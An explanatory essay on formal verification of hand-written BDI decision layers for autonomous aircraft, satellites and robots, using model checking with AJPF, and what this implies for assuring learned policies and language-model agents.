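# What verified hand-authored agent decision layers imply for assuring learned and language-model agents

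## What are authored decision layers, learned policies and language-model agents?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do, and when, in pursuit of goals that people have set. Examples include drones, driverless cars and some software assistants. These systems differ in how their decision rules are made. In some, engineers hand-write the rules for high-level choices, which form an authored decision layer. A common form of this layer is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans to choose actions. Other systems follow a learned policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions, usually a neural network, that a training procedure fits to data or reward. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools.

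The difference matters for showing that such a system is safe. Researchers can check a BDI agent's choices exhaustively by machine because the choices are finite and the conditions for each one are written in the program text. A learned policy or a language model has no text that sets out the conditions for its choices.

### One encounter, three systems

When two aircraft approach each other head-on and there is danger of collision, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* requires each to alter its heading to the right. An unmanned aircraft has to make the same choice.

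In an authored layer, a choice can be written as a single line that anyone can read and object to. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, gives the example IF aircraft_approaching_head_on THEN turn_right. But if the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision much more likely, so a sensible pilot would turn left. The team added plans for that case and split the requirement into three versions, for when the other aircraft is about to turn right, when it is about to turn left, and when its intention is unknown.

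ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues whichever advisory, such as a right turn, scores best in the current situation. Its designers used optimisation to compute a table with a score for each possible advisory in each situation. The table is too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a neural network that was trained to approximate the table and performed as well in simulation.

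*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) applies language models to keeping small drones apart. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) reports simulated encounters between ships, for which the head-on rule is also a turn to starboard. One tool raises a risk alert, a second module fetches navigation data and proposes a manoeuvre, and the system carries it out. In one run, the system recognised the head-on situation at 99 seconds and had completed a compliant manoeuvre by 460 seconds. That run is evidence that the system can make the right choice, but it doesn't show that the system always would, and the model contains no line that could be inspected to settle the question.

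### Inside a BDI agent

In the early 2010s a group centred on Liverpool and the nearby Daresbury Laboratory built a BDI agent, the Executive, to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft through civil airspace. Webster, Cameron and colleagues call the BDI vocabulary a metaphor in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. A belief is a statement in the agent's database, such as "the flight phase is cruise", and it may be incomplete or wrong. A goal is something the agent is meant to bring about, such as a completed mission. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to but not yet finished.

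The plans come from a plan library, the finite set that the programmers supply. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs or goals that must hold before it may use the plan) and a list of steps. An early version of the Executive had 23 plans, and Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, print the one for a head-on intruder. In plain words it runs roughly like this:

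```
WHEN  a head-on intruder alert arrives
IF    the agent believes that the flight phase is X
THEN  store X and adopt the belief "flight phase: emergency avoid"
      send "emergency avoid on" to the autopilot
```

The agent works in a repeating cycle. Suppose the aircraft is cruising and the sensor unit has sent an alert. The agent first takes in perceptions and messages, and the alert becomes a new belief, which counts as an event. The agent then looks through the library for plans triggered by that event and tests their guards. The guard above holds with X equal to "cruise". The agent then selects the plan and commits to it, which puts the plan's steps on the stack of an intention. Finally, it executes steps from that stack, and the cycle begins again. The original code also locks the steps together so that no other intention can run between the change of belief and the message to the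 autopilot. Once the sensor unit reports that the danger has passed, a companion plan restores the stored phase and the flight continues towards its goal.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes BDI intentions as commitments that persist until some condition calls for reconsideration. This persistence guards against goal drift and endless replanning during long tasks.

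Because each choice has a trigger and a guard, the agent's record of a run can also serve as an explanation. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) give the example of a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store and goes to waypoint C when its operator expected waypoint B. The operator can trace the reason through the stored data, from a sensor reading to the resulting belief in an obstacle, and then to the plan which that belief triggered. The architecture is a proposal that they had not yet built.

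The weakness of this arrangement is that the library contains only the plans its authors thought to write. When an event arrives and no plan has both a matching trigger and a true guard, the agent has no prepared response.

### The layers below the choice

In the later version of the Executive, the agent only selects the emergency phase, so the plan above does not contain the word "right". A separate route planner then computes a path to the right and around the intruder, and the flight control system works out the movements of the engine and control surfaces. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, describes this division as typical of autonomous systems and uses a different method of analysis for each layer.

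| Layer | Its part in the head-on encounter | How engineers examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: discrete, high-level choices | Switch from "cruise" to "emergency avoid" | Formal verification of the decisions |
| Control: continuous dynamics | Fly the avoiding turn | Mathematical analysis, with tests in simulation |
| Hardware: sensors, engines, actuators | Detect the intruder, move the control surfaces | Tests in real environments |

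Learned components are used in this scheme, mostly below the agent or beside it. In a later paper also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes an agent that coordinates image classifiers, motion planners and fault monitors. Luckcuck and colleagues likewise confine neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying camera images.

The agent receives much less detail than the sensors measure. A detector might report an aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8° at 161.3 knots. Webster and colleagues point out that the agent could store those numbers exactly, round them, or store only a statement that the aircraft is at a safe separation. This last kind of statement, which is either true or false, is a belief predicate. According to Dennis, agents rarely base a choice on exact sensor values; another component monitors the value and signals the agent when it crosses a threshold.

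This abstraction makes exhaustive checking feasible because a handful of true-or-false statements has a finite number of combinations, while the positions of two aircraft do not. But the statements may not match the world. In one set of simulations, the predicate for an intruder came from a placeholder sensor that reacted to any aircraft within 20,000 feet, whether or not it was on a collision course. An agent can respond correctly to a report of an intruder that isn't there, or fly straight on because no sensor has reported a real one. Fisher and colleagues claim only that their method can guarantee the agent's choices given its beliefs, not what happens in the sky.

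### Where a learned rule is stored

A neural network's decision rule is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce an advisory, the network multiplies and adds its inputs through successive layers of these weights. An engineer can feed in any encounter and see the resulting advisory, but no single weight stands for "intruder" or "turn right", and no guard states when the network would turn left. Fisher and colleagues called the reasons behind such systems "often quite opaque", and held that this makes them very hard to develop, control and analyse. Their remark is more than a decade old, but networks still store their decision rules this way. Properties of a network can still be proved, but the proof has to work through the arithmetic because there is no explicit rule to read.

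A language-model agent's rule is spread across the model's weights, the written instructions the model receives, and the ordinary code around the model. Most of it is in the weights, which are far more numerous than those of a collision-avoidance network. Fan and Lan argue that the surrounding runtime, which keeps state, assembles the model's input, executes tools and handles recovery from errors, increasingly defines what a language agent is. An engineer can read the instructions and the code. The instructions may include a sentence such as "turn right when an aircraft approaches head-on", but that sentence is an input to the model, and whether the output conforms to it depends on the weights and the rest of the input.

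An explanation from the model does not fill the gap either. The text that *Navigation-GPT* produces for a ship's operator may be sensible and useful, but it is another output of the same weights, whereas a BDI agent's explanation comes from the record of the trigger and guard that selected the plan.

### Verification, testing, assurance and certification

Testing means running a system on selected cases and looking at the results. Formal verification means using mathematical or logical methods to prove that a description of a system, or the program itself, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case that the description allows.

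In a toy example from Dennis, a robot has two plans, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The two beliefs give four possible situations, and a checker goes through all of them. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the error appears only when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, so a tester who tried each separately would miss it.

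The Executive had a similar fault. It received new fuel readings at three points in a mission but deleted the old reading at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route the aircraft could not complete. Simulated flights never revealed the fault because the aircraft had enough fuel in every scenario that Webster and colleagues tried. Program model checking, which runs a program through every possible branch in a given model of its environment, found it in under six minutes. After the team added the missing deletion, the full check passed in about two hours.

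Testing can find problems that verification misses. A proof covers only the stated property and the modelled environment, and for most of their checks Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate. A flight test uses real sensors, or at least simulated ones with their own quirks, and sometimes exposes an assumption that nobody had thought to question.

Assurance is the broader work of building justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use. It draws on proofs, tests, fault analysis and experience in service, often presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by that evidence. Certification involves an outside authority. The manufacturer of a new aircraft type submits evidence to a regulator, which issues a type certificate once it is satisfied that the aircraft complies with the rules. Fisher and colleagues describe this process as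 a negotiation. They note that a safety argument for a piloted aircraft normally assumes, with little further analysis, that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, the manufacturer can examine that assumption in detail. However, Webster and colleagues warn that a proof of conformity with the Rules of the Air is only part of the evidence needed for certification.

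### Always and eventually

Verifying a property requires first stating it exactly. For systems that run over time, the usual notation is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Two of these operators matter most here. □p, read "always p", means that p is true from now on. ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later moment.

The position of an operator changes a formula's meaning. The formula □(taxiing ⇒ clearance) requires that the aircraft has clearance whenever it is taxiing, while taxiing ⇒ □clearance requires that an aircraft taxiing now has clearance from now on. Operators can also be combined, so □◇p means that p keeps coming true, however long the run. Webster and colleagues used this form to require that the Executive never stops checking for messages from air traffic control.

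The taxiing rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If an aircraft breaks the rule, it does so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is enough to prove the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The Executive's head-on rule took the form □(intruder ⇒ ◇emergency avoid), meaning that whenever there is an intruder, the emergency phase eventually follows. (In the actual checks, both formulas are about the agent's beliefs.) No finite recording can refute this requirement, since an aircraft that has not yet reacted might still react a second later. The requirement is also weak, because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a reaction that comes too late to prevent a collision still satisfies it. Adding a time limit, such as a maximum of two seconds between alert and reaction, turns the requirement into a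 safety property, which a timed recording can refute. Some of the Liverpool work reserves "liveness" for □◇ and calls plain ◇ "reachability", but the broader sense is more convenient here.

A model checker could establish properties of both sorts for the Executive because it could follow every branch of the whole program. Nobody has a program of that kind for a learned policy or a language model. Engineers can still put authored code around the model, such as a gate that intercepts each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. Which guarantees hold only for the authored program itself, and which could authored code also provide for an agent that nobody wrote by hand?

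## What does verifying a BDI agent prove?

A successful check proves that a BDI agent's program makes the choices its specification requires on every run that a stated environment model allows. The Liverpool group usually made that model very permissive, allowing almost any sensor report at any time. The result therefore doesn't depend on a theory of how aircraft or satellites move, but it also doesn't prove where they end up.

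### Running the agent's own code

The group wrote its agents in Gwendolen, a programming language in which the programmer supplies initial beliefs, goals and plans. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes MCAPL, the framework for checking such programs. It consists of a Java toolkit for building interpreters, which read an agent's plans and carry out its reasoning cycle, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that extends an existing checker for Java programs.

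AJPF runs the agent program itself, whereas many model checkers need someone to build a simplified model of the program first. The program runs inside its interpreter, on a special Java virtual machine that can save its state and return to it later. Whenever the agent requests its perceptions, the environment model makes a random selection from a list of possible ones. An ordinary run would continue from a single selection, but AJPF tries every one, following each as far as it leads before going back for the next. If a branch reaches a state that the search has already visited, AJPF drops it, because following it again would reveal nothing new. This lets a finite search cover runs that never end.

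AJPF tests the property as the search proceeds. It converts the formula into an automaton, which here means a small machine that steps through the agent's states and detects any run that breaks the formula. Usually at the end of each reasoning cycle, AJPF looks up the truth of the formula's basic statements in the agent's own data. These statements come in five kinds:

| Statement | When it is true |
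|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the last action to change the environment, and the agent took it |
| P f | f holds in the environment model |

If any run violates the formula, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. Formulas can cover beliefs and intentions as well as actions, so engineers can specify both a choice and the reasons for it. For example, □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe) requires that a car's agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe to do so.

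### Two plans and four cases

The toy robot with one plan for obstacles and one for paths is small enough to check by hand. We can write its requirement as □(B obstacle ⇒ ◇A stop), which means that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it eventually tries to stop. Suppose the interpreter uses the first listed plan whose guard holds.

| Believes obstacle | Believes path | Plans that apply | Result if the path plan comes first | Result if the stop plan comes first |
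|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | No action | No action |
| Yes | No | Stop | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follow | Follows | Follows |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Follows | Stops |

If the path plan came first, AJPF would find a run in which both beliefs persist and the robot follows the path forever. That run would be enough to refute the formula, even if other runs satisfied it because the path disappeared and the robot stopped.

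The programmer can repair the fault by putting the stop plan first, or by extending the guard of the path plan so that the plan reads "follow the path if you believe there is one and do not believe there is an obstacle". A guard is harder to overlook than a priority set only by the order of the plans, because it is written in the plan itself.

Dennis reports that faults of this kind are typical of those the method finds, in which the programmer has thought about each event separately but has not decided what should happen when several occur together.

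### How fast the cases multiply

Each additional true-or-false input doubles the number of combinations that can reach the agent at one step, and a run has many steps.

| True-or-false inputs | Combinations at one step | Sequences over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. AJPF doesn't have to follow every sequence separately, because many lead to the same state. But it still has to try every combination of perceptions from each distinct state in which new ones can arrive.

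In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) checked an agent that moves a satellite into formation in low Earth orbit. With one target position and no thruster failures, a check covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could break, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took nearly 79 minutes. For a stronger property, with added assumptions about repairs, the automaton became too large to build in reasonable time if all three thrusters could fail, so the team let only one of them fail. Checking "every combination" therefore means checking every combination of the inputs on a list, which engineers sometimes shorten so that the check will finish. The team printed the list beside each result, so readers can see what is missing.

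In the group's tests with auctions and task-sharing agents, the number of states also grew exponentially with the number of agents. Each step is slow in AJPF because moving from one agent state to the next requires executing many low-level Java instructions. In a test with two rubbish-collecting robots, AJPF took 9 hours to cover 23,655 states. SPIN, a widely used model checker, had covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds on an earlier translation of the same example.

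Engineers can reduce the search by ruling out combinations of inputs they don't expect. Dennis gives the example of a cruise control agent with four inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. With all sixteen combinations allowed, one check covered 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. The team then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals. This cut the check to 1,677 states and under 8½ minutes.

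The saving depends on an assumption that real drivers may break. To show the risk, the team removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The altered program still passed in the restricted environment but failed in the unrestricted one. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor built from the same written assumptions detected the violation and raised a warning. The monitor alerts the operator that the guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Engineers still have to decide how the system should respond, for example by handing control to a human or switching to a fail-safe mode.

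### Why verify choices instead of outcomes?

Fisher and colleagues argue that the most crucial thing to verify about an autonomous system is that its agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They express the idea in a formula:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ.

One of their reasons is practical. Nobody has an exact model of the real world or can be certain what an action will cause. Better models reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, whereas a checker can examine all of the agent's choices.

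Their other reason is an analogy with people. We regard a person as behaving safely if they take account of the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. If the information turns out to be wrong, we don't usually conclude that the person chose to cause harm. Fisher and colleagues want to judge agents the same way, which requires distinguishing accidental from deliberate danger.

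Suppose a rescue robot brings a wall down on a survivor. If it had no belief that the wall was unstable, it lacked information, and the remedy is a better sensor or a better model of the site. If it believed the wall would fall and pushed anyway, its plans were at fault. A property about the robot's beliefs and intentions can distinguish these cases, while a test that records only outcomes can't. Fisher and colleagues call the agent in the first case "innocent" and regard deliberate danger as potentially more serious, since few safeguards could protect people from a robot that set out to harm them.

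The formula is best read as a principle, because AJPF can't check it as written. AJPF's property language applies B only to simple facts, without temporal operators, so it can't express "the agent believes that φ eventually leads to something bad". A Gwendolen agent also doesn't need to predict consequences to choose a plan. Its engineers usually judge the consequences in advance and build that judgement into a predicate such as "safe" and into the guards that use it. They then check a property like □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe). This rules out actions that go against a warning the agent already has, which is narrower than ruling out deliberate harm in the everyday sense.

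### From choices to outcomes

Engineers can extend a guarantee about an agent's choices to the whole system by stating their assumptions about the other components and justifying those assumptions by other means. In this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that holds if its surroundings behave as specified, and a logical argument combines these guarantees.

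Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person after an earthquake. The environment model randomly determines whether the robot perceives a human. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

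Neither result is about a real person. To prove that the robot finds one, the team assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays still. Suppose the robot never believes it sees anyone. By the second AJPF result, it comes to believe that it has visited every square, including the human's. Under the assumptions, it really was in that square and so believed it saw the human, which is a contradiction. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees the human, and the first assumption means that the human is really there. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the argument for this grid.

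If the human moves, the proof fails, because the robot and the human might never occupy the same square at the same time. If rubble hides the human from the sensor, the robot may leave a survivor behind. Fisher and colleagues argue that the robot is still not incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

The same method works for a team in which a second robot lifts rubble. AJPF can check separately that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found a human, and that the lifter frees the human after receiving the message. If messages always arrive, then whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. Checking the robots separately avoids a search through all their joint states.

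A different version of the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. Checking the agent alone cannot prove that this robot finishes, because the sensors may never indicate that. AJPF can prove that the robot forms the intention to free the human. It can also prove that the robot comes to believe it has succeeded, provided that such an intention is always followed by a belief that the rubble is clear.

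The satellite agent has a similar limit. Fisher and colleagues can't prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path, because that would require that nothing in its environment ever knocks it off. Instead, they divide the requirement so that engineers must show that the sensors will eventually detect a departure from the path, and AJPF can prove that an agent which believes it is off the path will form an intention to return. For a satellite that might suffer an unfixable fault, AJPF established the weaker property that eventually the agent either believes permanently that it is on the path or has told ground control about a problem.

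These checks found faults that earlier tests had missed. Before the model checking, the team had tested the satellite software in simulation, with a program called a "gremlin" that caused hardware failures, and on a physical rig where people could push the satellites off course. The model checker then exposed cases in which information changed very quickly. For example, a thruster could be reported as newly broken after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre, or as broken again after it had been repaired. The team added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues mention another fault, in which the satellite tried to go to two places at once when a request to move elsewhere arrived while it was recovering its path.

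Components that are not BDI agents need other verification methods. Dennis describes a rescue rover that should go to its charger whenever it needs to recharge. One agent must send a recharge message when it believes the battery is low, and another must respond by making the charger the target. The route planner isn't a BDI agent, so the team modelled its algorithm in the formal method Event-B and proved that every suggested route includes the target. The first agent must then tell the control system to follow the route. Even with these proofs, the rover might stop with a flat battery if the battery monitor never reported a low charge.

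The cruise control agent depends on a similar connection. Loos and colleagues had already proved that a car avoids collisions if it obeys a formula for the safe distance to the car in front. Dennis and colleagues separately showed that their agent, which also had goals such as reaching the speed limit, accelerates only when it believes that doing so is safe. The two results fit together only if some component correctly calculates whether the distance is safe and delivers the answer to the agent in time.

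### What a verified agent can still get wrong

An agent with poor beliefs can pass verification. The stopping robot satisfies its property if someone covers its camera, because it never believes there is an obstacle. Whether ignorance is enough to pass depends on how the property is worded. Dennis and colleagues state their safety requirement as □B¬bad, meaning the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, but they paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which would be □¬B bad. The second formula is weaker, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies it but fails the first.

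Fisher and colleagues accept that an agent's beliefs can be wrong, so they split the question of whether a system is correct into whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. They address the choices and leave the beliefs to other analyses. This division is reasonable for a battery gauge or a thruster sensor, whose error rates engineers can measure. When a learned model turns camera images into beliefs, assurance depends more on the analysis of those beliefs.

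The comparison with people supports their position less than it appears, because we also blame people for failing to find things out. We call a driver careless for changing lanes without looking, even if the driver sincerely believed the lane was empty. Engineers can write some of these duties into the specification, as the aircraft team did by requiring the agent to keep checking for messages, but they have to think of each one themselves.

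A property can also omit what matters. A robot that stops when it is switched on and never moves again satisfies the stopping requirement. Engineers also can't add a deadline to an "eventually" requirement in AJPF, because its property language has no clock. When Dennis and her collaborators needed time limits for cars joining a convoy, they checked a simplified version of the agent in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. They continued to check the full program in AJPF, without the time limits.

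The proof also depends on the software that produces it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged in the MCAPL paper that they had not proved that their interpreter for another agent language, GOAL, matched that language's definition. This matters less if the finished machine runs the same interpreter than if the manufacturer switches to a faster one after the check, because AJPF executes the interpreter together with the agent, and many faults in it would show up as bad choices. AJPF could also miss a belief that appears and disappears within a single reasoning cycle, since it normally tests properties only at the end of a cycle.

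The abstraction also needs scrutiny. For the satellite, the team read the code that turns sensor data into beliefs and listed by hand every belief it could produce. They hoped to automate this later so that nobody would overlook an input. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so new perceptions could arrive only when the agent acted, and they excluded corrupted messages and malicious senders. The search would not find a fault that occurs only when a perception arrives during reasoning, a message is corrupted, or a sender is malicious.

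Dennis and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that their proofs rest on assumptions. Any proof about the physical world does, and they state their main assumptions as separate formulas that a critic can dispute one by one. A detailed simulation of the whole system hides its assumptions in code, where even its builders may lose track of them. The random environment is also cautious in an important respect, because it includes combinations that seem absurd but that a broken sensor could report, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. The reply is weaker for the hand-made list of inputs and the timing assumption, because these are built into the environment model and are not stated as premises in the final theorem.

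### Exporting the agent to other checkers

Later work tried to examine the program directly, as AJPF does, but with the speed of more mature tools. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster use AJPF to run the agent and record its states and transitions, then export the resulting graph to another checker.

Combining AJPF with SPIN saved no time on the simplest of six properties of a satellite leader. AJPF alone took 11 minutes 20 seconds, and the combination took one second longer. SPIN's own work took only 4 seconds, so nearly all the time went on running the agent to generate the graph. Exporting the graph to SPIN helps when engineers want to test many properties on it. It also helped with the most complex property, on which AJPF alone ran out of stack memory while the combination finished in about 22½ minutes. SPIN has been used and developed for decades, so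 there is more reason to trust its handling of temporal formulas than AJPF's. However, a certification authority might require evidence about both tools and about the link between them.

Exporting the model to PRISM, a checker for systems with probabilities, makes it possible to calculate how likely a property is to hold. The team modelled a simple unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a potential collision only 90% of the time. The agent evades when it believes there will be a collision, but it can't respond to one that the radar misses. AJPF labels each branch with its probability, and PRISM then calculates how likely it is that every potential collision leads to an evasive manoeuvre. The property refers to collisions in the environment model, whether or not the agent believes in them, so the agent can't satisfy it by failing to detect a collision. The result is only as accurate as the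 90% figure, and a real radar may fail more often in some conditions than in others.

Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, criticise AJPF because it is slow and because the match between agent languages and their interpreters is unproved. They instead use vGOAL, a specification language for autonomous decisions whose interpreter can serve as the decision-maker in the working system. Their translator uses the same decision process to generate a graph of states, and they give a proof that the graph is equivalent to the specification. Two established checkers then analyse the graph, NuSMV for what can or must happen and Storm for probabilities. To save work, the translator reuses the possible next states of any situation it has already processed.

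Yang and Holvoet tested the approach on a real logistics system with three mobile robots, a more practical case than most earlier examples. However, a vGOAL specification includes the effects of actions and the probability that each action succeeds, so engineers have to supply more information about the world than they would for a random stream of perceptions. The proof of equivalence doesn't establish that this information is true.

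## What did verification establish for unmanned aircraft?

Verification established that the Executive, the agent in charge of one simulated aircraft, made the choices specified by 23 requirements, provided that its sensors, route planner and flight controls worked as intended. The Liverpool group published its fullest results in 2014, after a smaller study in 2011. Much of the difficulty was in turning rules written for pilots into formulas about an agent's beliefs. Large parts of some rules ended up in the assumptions.

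### Three rules in 2011

Webster and colleagues began with three rules from the UK's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. The first was the head-on rule. The second requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and the third forbids taxiing without permission. They avoided rules about specific heights and distances because their model didn't include physical space. They also wanted rules that might conflict, as the two about turning do when an intruder approaches head-on near an aerodrome.

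The team built the decision-maker twice, as a set of if-then rules in SPIN's modelling language and as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. Both versions satisfied all three rules, with alerts about intruders and course corrections able to arrive at any moment. Each check took milliseconds in SPIN and minutes or hours in AJPF. The team still developed the Gwendolen version further, partly because it was easier to connect to a flight simulator.

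For SPIN, an exception resolved the conflict between the turning rules by applying the left-turn rule only when no object was approaching. The printed formula for the Gwendolen agent has no such exception. Both rules passed, so the agent cannot have held all the beliefs that would trigger both rules at any point when AJPF tested the formulas. That result depends on how this program records its beliefs, so a later change to the program could undo it.

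The team also planted a typical programming mistake by removing the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. The altered agent turned right to avoid the object and then left to correct its course. AJPF detected the mistake when the team checked the head-on rule.

When they later added plans for an intruder that was about to turn left, the original head-on formula no longer described what a good pilot would do, so they replaced it with the three versions described earlier. Someone who understands flying has to judge whether a revision like this improves the formula or excuses bad behaviour, because model checking can't determine this.

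### The Executive and its subsystems

The 2014 version of the Executive flew complete missions through simulated UK airspace, in eleven phases from waiting at the departure ramp to taxiing at the destination. It received information from seven subsystems: the air traffic control radio, the detect-and-avoid sensor, a service reporting weather and closed airspace, the fuel system, the navigation system, the route planner, and the vehicle health monitor.

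The Executive polls these subsystems, requesting new information from each in turn. Webster and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a burst of messages couldn't overwhelm the agent. It also reduces the number of states that AJPF has to search. However, an intruder alert has to wait until the Executive next polls the sensor.

Eight of the 23 requirements came from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the competent behaviour people expect of a pilot whether or not it is in the rules. Some of these would sound absurd as instructions to a person, such as the requirement that the agent stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

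### How a rule becomes a formula

In the 2014 study, the head-on rule became the formula introduced earlier, with both parts stated as beliefs:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B emergency avoid)

The formula combines the rule's conditions, "head-on" and "danger of collision", into a single belief, which the detect-and-avoid sensor supplies. It omits the turn to the right, which the team left to the route planner and the flight controls, assuming that both would work correctly. The 2011 formula still required the agent to believe that its direction was to the right. As the simulated aircraft became more realistic, the turn moved to other components and the verified claim became weaker.

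Two more collision rules became exactly the same formula, so three of the 23 requirements rest on one proved fact. One of the two rules requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. The other forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues argue that the translation is adequate because changing phase is the Executive's only possible response to an intruder. That is true of their design, but it is an odd reading of "all possible measures", since an agent with fewer options could satisfy the duty more easily.

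Other requirements lost less in translation, though each still depends on something outside the agent:

| Requirement | What the team checked about the agent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do not taxi without clearance | It believes it is taxiing only if it believes it has clearance | Whether the aircraft goes only where it has clearance to go |
| Pay attention to air traffic control | It keeps polling the radio, however long the run | Whether the radio passes on every instruction |
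| Check the fuel before taxiing | It has a fuel reading when it orders the taxi route | Whether the reading is right and the fuel is sufficient |
| Re-plan around closed airspace | After a closure notice, it requests a new route, receives one and orders it flown | Whether the new route avoids the closure |

Some formulas are stricter than the rules behind them. One rule forbids departure for certain destinations when the aircraft can't contact them by radio and the forecast there is poor. Under the team's formula, an agent that believes these conditions hold while it is at the ramp must stay there forever, even if the weather clears. Another formula requires the agent to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. The team acknowledged that it might be preferable to let the agent give up on an impossible mission.

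Some of the rules' wording also has no natural translation into temporal logic. For example, after landing, an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". "Eventually" is too weak, and "immediately" may be impossible. The team suggested using an operator for the next step of a run, or a model checker with a clock, but didn't attempt this rule.

### The fuel fault

When Webster and colleagues first checked the Executive against their list, most of the properties held but some did not. The fuel fault described earlier showed up as a violation of this one:

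□(B fuel reading ⇒ ◇¬B fuel reading)

The agent must eventually delete every fuel reading that it believes, so that an old one doesn't remain beside a new one.

AJPF had reached only 28 states when it reported the violation. The team repeated the check in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every stage. In the faulty state, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh airport and returned to the ramp, but the agent still had a reading of 200 litres. This suggested a fault in the plans for approach and landing, but the team checked those plans and found that they deleted their reading correctly.

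The mistake was much earlier in the mission, where the plans never deleted the reading that the Executive received before taxiing out. The counterexample showed the team a bad state, but they had to read the code to find the cause. After the repair, AJPF covered 365 new states in 1 hour 58 minutes and found no error.

The simulated flights had not revealed the fault because, with plenty of fuel, the old and new readings both lead the agent to approve the route. The fault changes a flight only when the old reading is high enough for the next route and the true level is not. This could happen if the aircraft were minutes from the end of its mission with too little fuel to approach and land, a case nobody had simulated.

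AJPF's log records no backtracking before the error, so the violation was on the first run it followed and finding it did not depend on exhaustive search. It mattered more that the team had written a requirement about the agent's beliefs and had a tool that could inspect them. A simulator that logged those beliefs and compared them with the same requirement might also have exposed the leftover reading. Exhaustive search was essential for the second result, that the repaired program has no such error, because that claim covers every branch.

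### The 500-foot test

The Rules of the Air forbid aircraft to fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues took 500 feet as the minimum safe distance between aircraft. Their usual environment model contained no distances, so with it they could check only that an alert about the 500-foot limit eventually led to the emergency-avoid phase.

To check the distance itself, they built a second environment model with headings, speeds and positions, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needed to avoid an intruder. In this model, one intruder flies straight towards the unmanned aircraft at the same height and never gives way. Once the intruder comes within sensor range, the agent enters the emergency-avoid phase and the aircraft turns right. When the intruder is out of range again, the agent resumes the cruise and the aircraft turns left towards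 its route.

The property was □¬B separation unsafe, which means that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. The environment model gives the agent this belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the agent cannot be wrong about the distance in this test. A guarantee about the agent's beliefs is therefore also a guarantee about the modelled aircraft.

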